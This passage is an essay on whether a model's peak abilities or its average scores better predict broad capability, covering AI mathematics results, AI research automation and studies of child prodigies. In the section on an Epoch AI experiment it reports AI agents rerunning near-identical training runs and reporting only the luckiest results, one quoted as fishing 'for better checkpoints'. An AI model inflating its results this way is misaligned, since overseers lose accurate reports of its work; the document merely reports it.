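Jones and colleagues used the ten largest scores in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. On a logarithmic scale, their average error corresponded to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a rival method that used the mean and spread of all the scores in the sample. The rival method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. However, chance can easily affect ten values, and a small sample may include none of the highest-scoring queries.

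This is a clear case in which the peaks in a small sample forecast better than its average. But they were forecasting another peak in the same model, and the result gives no reason to expect that peaks would also be better at predicting a mean.

### Picking the best of many noisy runs

A verified solution is real however many attempts it took. But the highest of many measured success rates is likely to be lower when measured again, because of the inflation of maxima described earlier. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this inflation for language models in *The Capability Frontier*.

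The researchers asked how accurate a system would be if it sent each question to whichever of 21 models was best at it. They ran every model ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. The obvious way to estimate this accuracy is to take the highest of the 21 measured success rates for each question and average these over all the questions.

If all 21 models have the same 10% chance of answering a question correctly, choosing between them can't help. But with one run each, there is an 89% chance that at least one model gets it right and appears to have a 100% success rate. With ten runs each, the highest measured rate still averages about 31%.

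To correct for this, the researchers calculated the inflated figure for different numbers of runs G and fitted a curve such as

inflated figure = α + β/G^λ

As G grows, the last term approaches zero, leaving α, the corrected figure. Fitting this simple curve well takes about 50 runs. They had ten, so they used a more flexible version and checked it against artificial data and a separate statistical model.

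The correction was small on average, lowering accuracy from 89.4% to 88.8%, while the best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. The drop was larger on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, where accuracy fell from 53.6% to 49.1%. Inflation is greatest when a model succeeds about half the time, but these models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most questions. Models that score near zero are a harder case, because one lucky success in ten runs can make a 1% success rate look like 10%.

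According to the paper's title, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure is a reduction in errors, and it assumes a free and perfect judge that picks a correct answer whenever any of the 21 models produces one in ten tries. Always choosing the best model cuts errors by 54%. With the judge, accuracy on GPQA Diamond reaches 100%, but this means little because each question has four options and the judge has 210 answers to choose from.

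### From one skill to broad capability

PassUntil and hinted scaling laws use smaller models' performance on a skill to forecast a larger model's performance on the same skill. Hu and colleagues predicted HumanEval scores from HumanEval results, and van Adrichem and colleagues did the same with GSM8K. Neither team checked whether a small model with unusually many rare successes on one benchmark had a successor that was better at everything else.

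Yu and colleagues came closest to testing breadth. They found that assisted success on one coding benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.95 with post-trained scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. This shows that the measure isn't tied to one set of problems, but both benchmarks test only coding. A base model's general strength could also produce both the assisted success and the post-trained scores, and the study doesn't compare assisted success with an average over many subjects.

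Some indirect evidence suggests that rare successes reflect abilities shared by models of the same generation more than abilities unique to one model. Of the 165 FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI had seen solved, 140 were solved in at least two of its six groups of runs, and GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run had.

Weak models can also rank differently by their best attempts than by their average accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on their part of Humanity's Last Exam. Pass@5 and average accuracy put 17 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order. Pass@50 and average accuracy did so for only 11 pairs, about what chance would produce. On AIME, the two rankings were identical up to 50 attempts. Nobody has trained larger versions of these models to test which ranking better predicts capability after scaling.

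These methods may improve the average score as a predictor more than they improve the peak score. In the ten-test model, the one working test predicted broad capability better than the mean did only because the other nine were at the floor. Hints or repeated sampling could make those nine informative again, and if they became as informative as the tenth, the mean would again be the better predictor.

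## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is a recent example of a peak ability. In 2024, language models struggled with mathematics contests for school pupils. Two years later, they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Some people concluded that other fields would soon see similar progress, and results from those fields are now becoming available. These results show how closely other abilities have kept up with mathematics. They can't cleanly separate peak ability from average ability as predictors, because the models that are best at mathematics also tend to have high average scores.

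### From contests to open problems

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 models solved hardly any problems in a high-school contest. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although in some cases a similar solution may already have been in the literature.

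In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of work for a single agent if all of them ran the whole time. Patel counts hundreds of other important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had pursued for decades.

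Few forecasters expected results like these. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites that survey and compares other forecasts, including Todd's own from August 2025, with the results.

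| What the forecast was about | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task done 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
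| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most but did not expect a score of 97% until 2030. Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insights, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. The gap turned out to be small. Within mathematics, rising benchmark scores were a good sign that AI would soon solve open problems.

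Mathematics did not beat every forecast, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Judged by these forecasts, the unexpected peak at the end of 2025 was in hacking rather than mathematics.

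The rise in 2026 also looks more sudden in percentages than in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Todd admits overlooking that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The odds of solving a problem rose about 23-fold in 2026, as scores went from 40.7% to 94%. In 2025 they rose about 34-fold from the 2% that models scored before OpenAI's o3, but only about twofold from o3's 24%. So it's hard to say how much of the surprise was real acceleration.

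### From mathematics to AI research

Earlier in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He reasoned that AI is already extremely good at well-scoped mathematical problems with checkable answers, and that this is the kind of work that advances AI research. A developer wants to know whether a new training recipe gives a better model and doesn't much care about the theory behind it. Patel expects that once AI does the research, each year will bring as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and the resulting models will be better at everything.

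Patel accepts that progress within mathematics has been lopsided. He quotes Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas it leads to, while an AI company would gain a great deal from answering a long list of small questions.

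Patel's forecast depends on a model that proves theorems being followed by one that is good at AI research, and on developers using that second model to build its successors. It could come true even if proving theorems doesn't improve a model's other skills, such as writing. Most peaks have no effect on a model's successor, as the first section explained, but a peak in AI research would affect it directly. If Patel is right, the peak in mathematics is only an early sign of one in AI research, which could predict later breadth better than any average does.

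Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

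The fast forecast assumes that AI researchers can keep making much better AI with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data, and that each improvement speeds up the next for a long time. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to justify high confidence in it. His disagreement with Patel has little to do with mathematics. Someone could be as impressed as Patel by the Navier–Stokes proof and still agree with Erdil, because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for a larger computer when the work requires one.

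There is some evidence that the loop has started. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluation group METR found in its work at Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of the pace is also compatible with Erdil's view, which allows for a loop that starts and then fizzles out.

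### Longer software tasks

Outside mathematics, software has the best measurements. METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. They also report that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

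This growth surprised forecasters too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered her forecast much too conservative.

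Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth since March 2025 began above the 2-to-30-minute range, so the similar difficulty of tasks in that range doesn't explain it.

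A bigger problem is that the tests are tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons estimated from models' composite scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. A composite with such an error might still rank models correctly, but it would badly mislead someone who used it to decide how long a job to give a model.

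### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tests Patel's premise about AI research more directly. AI agents had to invent a post-training technique, and the researchers compared the agents' results with a recent method devised by people, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, took the test without having seen that method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

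On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and after adjustment for this, the part that followed the rules achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results, which can make a useless technique seem to work. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

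The human method was evidently hard to carry out as well as to devise. Two newer models had probably been trained on descriptions of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results.

The task had a clear numerical score, so by Patel's reasoning it should have suited AI. But the amount of computing needed to check an answer also matters. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing, and the result doesn't depend on luck. Testing an idea about training takes hours of computing, and the result is noisy. If each trial took 100 hours of chip time, the budget would have allowed only 30. Many agents can search for a proof at once, as they did for Navier–Stokes, while a search for a training method runs out of computing power much sooner. That sounds more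 like the world Erdil describes. However, the experiment covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Other tests of AI research also gave mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents a system that chose a research idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed the first round of peer review at a machine-learning workshop, though the workshop accepts 70% of submissions. The British government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities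 and judge which results to pursue.

### Taste and judgment

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick tried it on a wider range of work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition.

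Fable turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console and wrote six games for it from a single prompt, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing so. When asked to launch a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about upcoming public projects. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had written it, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

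The weaknesses showed when he asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also produced confident readings of the poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but never identified one without being told.

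*沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a similar lack of judgment. Wharton professor Mollick had Fable 5.2 lead a group of AI agents in building virtual worlds, and they made 328 in two days. When he told them to stop making new ones and polish what they had, they created a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules. But the article also says that, on first reading, a research paper by Fable was better than Mollick would expect from a second-year doctoral student.

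These are one user's impressions of tasks he chose himself. METR's tests gave similar results, though. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

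Some skills that children pick up easily also came late. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, the same month that another company's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The game took it about 112,000 steps over several months. This skill came long after contest mathematics, but it then improved very fast. In June a Fable model finished a related game, Pokémon FireRed, in about 50 hours, which the essay considers not far from the time a typical ten-year-old would need.

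### Training on mathematics alone

None of these comparisons shows whether learning mathematics caused anything else to improve. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning-tuned models on mathematics, other reasoning tasks (such as science questions, coding and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere.

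The researchers measured transfer by dividing a model's relative gain outside mathematics by its relative gain in mathematics. Suppose training raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and its score on other reasoning tasks from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%. The transfer is then 20%. A negative figure means the model got worse at the other tasks.

The released models differed in many ways besides their mathematics training, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems only. One copy learned by imitating worked solutions from a stronger model. Another learned by reinforcement, writing its own solutions and earning a reward when the final answer was right. Both copies improved at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement also improved in other areas, while the one trained by imitation often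 lost general abilities.

Huan and colleagues then looked inside the models for the reason. Imitation greatly changed the internal representations and the choice of words, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics, while reinforcement left both mostly intact. A plausible interpretation is that a model rewarded for its own successful attempts mostly learns to use its existing abilities better, whereas a model that copies another's solutions also has to adopt the other's habits.

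Two models could therefore have the same mathematics score but very different prospects in other areas, depending on how they reached it. This makes Sutskever's comparison of the two students more precise, because the difference comes from the method of practice rather than the number of hours. But the controlled experiment only compared one fairly small model before and after training, so it did not test whether a mathematical peak in a small model predicts a broadly capable larger one.

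### Why mathematics led

If gains in mathematical skill improve other skills, forecasters have good reason to watch mathematics closely. The reinforcement experiment supports some transfer of this kind, but the transfer would have to be large for mathematics to predict broad capability better than the average across tests does. In the ten-test model, the single test predicted as well as the mean only when about 0.4 of its specific skill carried over to later broad capability. Results within mathematics also cast some doubt on this explanation. Models that can settle famous conjectures have shown little sign of posing better mathematical questions, which should be one of the first skills to benefit.

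A training method that produces a narrow skill can spread to other domains even if the skill itself doesn't. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) points out that developers first built reasoning models to solve high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that the same methods now help in many other domains. A sudden peak in mathematics may therefore be an early sign of a new method that developers will soon apply more widely. But wider use can also take longer, as reinforcement learning produced superhuman chess and Go programs years before it did much for language models.

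Another explanation is that a common cause, such as more computing power or better data, improved most abilities at about the same time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss after pretraining, before any training in reasoning, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The faster decline began in the same year as the jump in mathematics, and extra mathematics practice in post-training can't have caused it. But OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so the figures may reflect better prediction of code more than general improvement.

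Patel's own research makes a common cause more plausible. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which can help with many subjects at once.

Mathematics got so far ahead of literary taste because its answers are easier to check. A common cause alone doesn't explain the gap. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can give one for a correct answer or a working program far more easily than for a well-chosen research direction. Todd's forecasts fit this explanation. Of the five formal ones, the two that missed badly were about contest programming and FrontierMath, both of which have checkable answers. The forecasts for revenue and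 for the use of AI at work were much closer, and Todd was right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The capability boundaries in *Prescriptive Scaling* also moved most in mathematics.

Ease of checking also explains why performance is uneven within mathematics, since proofs and counterexamples are easier to verify than the value of a new theory. It explains performance at inventing training methods less well, unless it also takes into account the resources each check takes and how noisy the result is. Everyday use follows a similar pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 little better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes but much better for difficult, complex or long tasks, and mentions that it solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

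The record best fits a combination of general improvement in the models and training with checkable answers, which pushed mathematics and programming well ahead of other abilities. If so, the size of the lead in mathematics is strong evidence of how easy mathematics is to check, but much weaker evidence of how well the next model will run a business. Patel agrees that current models are uneven. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos, though he notes that it does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did.

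A fairer test would start with models that had equal average scores in 2025 but different mathematics scores, and compare how broad their successors' abilities are. Such pairs may be hard to find, because the leading developers have all worked hard on mathematics.

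## Child prodigies and adult champions

Studies of human talent can follow an early peak directly because a person carries early abilities into adulthood, whereas a large language model is usually trained from scratch. Mozart, Tiger Woods and the mathematician Terence Tao were outstanding when young, while Beethoven, Michael Jordan and Charles Darwin seemed less remarkable. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) asked which pattern is typical of people who reach the highest level.

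Their review, published in *Science*, combines 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. It concludes that early stars and adult stars are mostly different people, and that among the very best adults, those who reached the highest peaks had done worse early on and had practised a wider range of activities. The review's numbers don't support Fortune's (2026) suggestion that its readers may have an advantage over the prodigies who made them feel inadequate at school.

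### Nearly 90% different people

The best data come from sport, where one meta-analysis (a study that pools many others) covered more than 50,000 athletes across every Olympic sport. In the pooled studies that followed teenagers forward, 18% of those who had competed at international junior championships went on to compete internationally as adults. Other studies looked back at the careers of international adult athletes and found that 28% had competed internationally as juniors.

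Güllich and colleagues combine the two figures with the formula

overlap = P/(1 + P(1 − R)/R)

where P is the share of early stars who succeed as adults (0.18) and R is the share of successful adults who were early stars (0.28). Suppose there are 100 international juniors, of whom 18 reach the same level as adults. Those 18 make up 28% of the adult group, so that group has about 64 members. The two groups together contain 100 + 64 − 18 = 146 people, and 18 of the 146, or about 12%, belong to both. The other 88% are the source of the claim that early and late stars are nearly 90% different people.

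This measure gives low figures even when early success matters a lot. If half of the star juniors succeeded as adults, and half of the successful adults had been star juniors, the overlap would be only a third.

The overlap is also low when the groups differ in size. The review reports that children in the top 1% on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. But the second group is five times the size of the first, so the figure would be 80% even if all those children became top earners. Graduates of elite British schools, about 1% of the population, and the top 5% of earners are 92% different people. If those group sizes are right, about 44% of the graduates became top earners, roughly nine times the rate in the whole population. A figure of 92% therefore doesn't rule out a close relationship, although attending an elite school may reflect family money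 as much as ability.

In chess, the review compares 77 players who ranked in the world's top ten for their age group before turning 14 with 26 who ranked in the adult top ten between 2015 and 2024. These two groups are also nearly 90% different people. Because so few players reach the adult top ten, even a 10% overlap means the early stars were far more likely to get there than other children who played chess.

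### A strong predictor that misses most winners

Güllich and colleagues also report that athletes who reached international junior championships had 49 times the odds of reaching international adult ones, compared with all other athletes. This figure comes from seven samples with 1.8 million athletes in total. An example with 100,000 young athletes shows how it fits with the low overlap. It uses the rates of 18% and 28%, and assumes that one athlete in 100 reaches the international junior level. (The real share is slightly lower.)

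| Group | Young athletes | Later reach international level | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| International juniors | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 463 | 0.47% |

The odds of success are 180 to 820 for the juniors and 463 to 98,537 for the rest, a ratio of about 47, close to the reported 49. The reported figure is a ratio of odds, although the review describes the juniors as 49 times "as likely" to succeed. In the table, the juniors' chance of success is about 38 times that of the rest.

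Most of the successful adults still come from the second row, because it contains 99 times as many people. A scout who filled 1,000 places with the international juniors would find 180 of the 643 future internationals and miss the other 463. Filling the places at random would find only about six.

If early and adult performance both followed bell curves, a correlation of about 0.67 between them would produce these numbers. That is nearly as high as the 0.71 correlation between a single test and general ability in the ten-test model. At 0.67, athletes three standard deviations above average as juniors would, on average, be about two above average as adults, which is still excellent but low enough for many others to overtake them. So even if junior performance is a good predictor of adult performance, the very few best juniors and the very few best adults will be mostly different people.

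In a post quoted on bubbles.town, the computer scientist Alex Dimakis similarly accuses the review of a base-rate fallacy, in this case forgetting how many more young people are not elite than are. He adds that elite young performers are 40 times more likely than the general population to be among the top adults. Dimakis concedes that the review acknowledges this, and Güllich and colleagues do explain that early stars have better odds but are far outnumbered by the rest.

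Their practical advice is harder to defend. They write that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for finding future world-class performers, and suggest looking for children who are above average but not at the top, and who also practise other disciplines seriously. They don't report whether such children reach world-class level more often than early top performers do, and the advice needs that comparison to support it. The overlap figures do give training programmes a good reason to keep admitting people at later ages, since a programme that admits only the best juniors will miss most future champions.

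### Did the best adults start out behind?

The more surprising claim is that early performance and peak performance are negatively related among the best adults. It rests on three comparisons.

| Field | Best adults | Adults just below them | Early measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 508 world-class athletes | 420 national-class athletes | Championship results from age 14 |
| Science | 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry | 1,595 nominees who didn't win | Citation ranking, from 28 years before the award or nomination |
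| Chess | 15 players who ranked in the world's top three | 9 who ranked fourth to tenth | Rating at age 14 |

On average, the best adults in each field had done worse early on than the adults just below them. The chess players who reached the top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than the others', but at 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower. A 62-point gap is modest, since the higher-rated player would be expected to score about 59% in games between the two.

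A child can trail other future champions and still be far ahead of most children. The review cites the former world chess champion Viswanathan Anand as someone who seemed less remarkable when young. A commenter on the newsletter The Common Reader objects that Anand played for India's adult team at 15 and was national champion at 16. Güllich and colleagues themselves note that many world-class adults had outperformed most of their peers as children.

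### How selection can reverse a relationship

Critics quickly suggested that the negative relationship came from selection bias, a distortion caused by who gets into the sample. Suppose 100 people take up a sport. Twenty do well both as children and as adults, 20 only as children, 20 only as adults, and 40 never do well.

| | Do well as adults | Don't do well as adults | Share who do well as adults |
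|---|---|---|---|
| Did well as children | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Didn't do well as children | 20 | 40 | 33% |

Early success raises the chance of adult success from 33% to 50%. If a researcher studies only people who were outstanding at some point, the 40 who never were are left out. Everyone in the study without early success then did well as an adult, because they could not have been included otherwise. The adult success rate is now 50% with early success and 100% without it, so early success appears to hurt, although no one's career has changed. The correlation between early and adult success falls from 0.17 to −0.5.

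Statisticians call this collider bias or Berkson's paradox, and Dimakis says it is the review's other mistake. The researcher Michel Nivard makes the same criticism in a passage quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025). Nivard argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the negative slope among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection".

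The overlap calculation also leaves out the 40 people in neither group. Of the 60 people in at least one group, 20 are in both, so 67% of the stars in this example are either early or late stars but not both, even though early success helps.

A developer could make the same mistake with small models. Suppose the developer keeps only models with either a high average score or one spectacular result. Among these, the models with a spectacular result will tend to have lower averages, even if spectacular results and averages are unrelated or mildly positively related across all the models. Anyone who studied only the models that were kept might conclude that a peak is a bad sign.

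### Testing the explanation on each comparison

The 100-person example works because early success was one way into the sample. All three comparisons seem to avoid this problem, because they group people by what they achieved as adults and then look back at their early years. A junior title doesn't qualify anyone as a national-class adult athlete or a top-ten adult chess player. A commenter at The Common Reader agrees that starting with elite adults would avoid the problem, but seems to be mistaken in saying that the *Science* study chose its people the way the example does.

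Selecting people by adult level alone doesn't reverse a simple positive relationship. If better adults had generally been better children, the world-class group would have a higher early average than the national-class group, and leaving out ordinary adults wouldn't change either average. A narrow range of adult performance would weaken the correlation but leave it positive. In the review, Güllich and colleagues similarly reject two other statistical explanations, restricted range and the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again, because neither would account for a negative relationship. They are right about simple cases, but the main text doesn't discuss selection bias.

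Early results may still create a selection effect indirectly, by influencing who ends up in the adult groups. Clubs give coaching and money to winning juniors. A weak junior who would at best become a national-class adult may therefore give up, while one improving fast enough to become world-class stays. The national-class group then loses its slow starters and the world-class group keeps them. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* argues more broadly that a study of successful people alone can show trade-offs that don't exist, because few adults reach the top, their success has many causes and they get there by different routes. Its simulations, and its data on chess players and athletes over time, show that these patterns depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

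Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asks whether the review has a collider problem, and adds that short players seem to do well in today's NBA. A short player has to be exceptionally good at something else to get into the league, so those who do can be as good as the tall players, even though height is an advantage in basketball.

This indirect kind of selection fits the Nobel comparison well. Other scientists make the nominations, and they may be impressed by a long record of influential papers or by one great discovery. Nominees without the long record would mostly have the great discovery, which is also what the prize rewards. Laureates could then have weaker early records than other nominees, even if early influence improves every scientist's chance of a prize.

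In sport, the explanation depends on how many athletes quit and why. With more than 900 athletes, chance is an unlikely cause. The result would also be hard to interpret if some of the underlying studies had found their national-class athletes through youth academies or squads, because those athletes would have been selected partly for early success.

Selection fits the chess comparison least well. Ratings determine who is in the top ten, and a player's rating at 14 has no direct effect on the ranking decades later. But the comparison has only 24 players. If the ratings of future top players at 14 have a standard deviation of 100 points, two groups drawn from so few players would typically differ by about 42 points by chance, so the 62-point gap is weak evidence. The players also grew up at different times, and a child's rating depends partly on access to coaching and strong tournaments.

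Even if all three comparisons are accurate, early success may still be a large advantage. In this invented example, the athletes are grouped only by their adult level.

| Group | Young athletes | Become national-class | Become world-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stars | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 300 | 100 |

Early stars make up 25% of national-class adults but only 17% of world-class adults, so a comparison of the two groups would show a weaker early record in the better group. Yet an early star has a 2% chance of becoming world-class, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. Early success raises the chance of reaching national class even more, perhaps because it brings enough support to reach that level but not world class.

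The critics are right that the negative relationship doesn't show that early success is harmful, but the simplest version of their explanation doesn't match how the three comparisons were set up. A reply from the review's authors might clarify how the underlying studies recruited people. *Macnamara CV 2026* (Macnamara, 2026), the CV of one of the review's co-authors, lists two later journal articles, on skilled performance and on the transfer of learning, but neither is a reply to the critics.

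### Specializing early or practising widely

Güllich and colleagues also compared how people had practised. Among juniors, the better athletes had started their main sport younger, practised it more and spent less time on other sports. Among adults, world-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less and spent more time on other sports. On average, they had played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence.

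Evidence from other fields points in the same direction. Forty-five German Nobel laureates had more experience in other disciplines and professions than 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates had also been less likely to win a scholarship as students and had taken longer to become professors. In a study of 911 operas by 59 composers, an opera tended to be more successful if its composer had already written many works across all genres, but less successful if the composer had already written many operas of the same kind.

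These differences are moderate. In the review, the effect of wider practice is 0.51 standard deviations in sport, 0.58 in science and 0.39 in music. If the amounts of practice follow bell curves, 0.51 means that a randomly chosen world-class athlete had practised other sports more than a randomly chosen national-class one about 64% of the time.

Breadth might help for three reasons. Children who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits them best. They may also become better learners because they meet different problems and teaching methods, and they may be less likely to get injured, burn out or get stuck in a field they no longer enjoy.

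Another possibility is that limited practice is a sign of talent. Someone who started a sport late, trained less than the competition and still became an Olympic champion probably had exceptional aptitude. A commenter at The Common Reader similarly suggests that people may need more talent to reach the top late than after an early start. Breadth would then be more common among champions without having helped them. Testing this properly would require randomly assigning children to different kinds of practice and waiting decades for the results.

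One study in the review partly avoids this problem by comparing different periods in the same careers. Among more than 26,000 scientists, film directors and artists, periods in which someone produced several especially influential works usually followed years of more varied work. Differences in talent between people can't explain that pattern. However, the study covers adults who already had long careers, so it provides little evidence about how children should practise.

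### Breadth of practice is not a high average

These results don't show that a model's average score is a better predictor than its peak. The review measures how much people practised other disciplines, not how good they were at them, so a child who plays three sports isn't necessarily comparable to a model that does fairly well on every test. A future Olympic rower may have spent years playing football and tennis badly. Nobody compared these children's average ability across disciplines with their best ability as a predictor.

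The adult outcome is also narrow, since an Olympic medal or a chess ranking reflects success in a single field. Most of the review therefore covers whether an early peak predicts a later peak in the same skill. It doesn't show whether star juniors became more capable in general. Studies that tested mathematically gifted children on more than one ability and followed them into adulthood come closer to answering that question.

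The results on practice help with interpreting an early peak. Suppose that children's early results depend equally on aptitude and hours of practice, that the two are unrelated, and that everyone who continues eventually practises enough for only aptitude to matter. Early results then correlate with adult results at 0.71. A scout who knew each child's hours and corrected for them could predict the adult results perfectly. Real careers are much less predictable, but a child who is nearly as good as the local champion after a tenth of the training may be the better prospect. This resembles Sutskever's comparison of the two programming students. The same correction might help with small models when developers know how much training data related to each skill.

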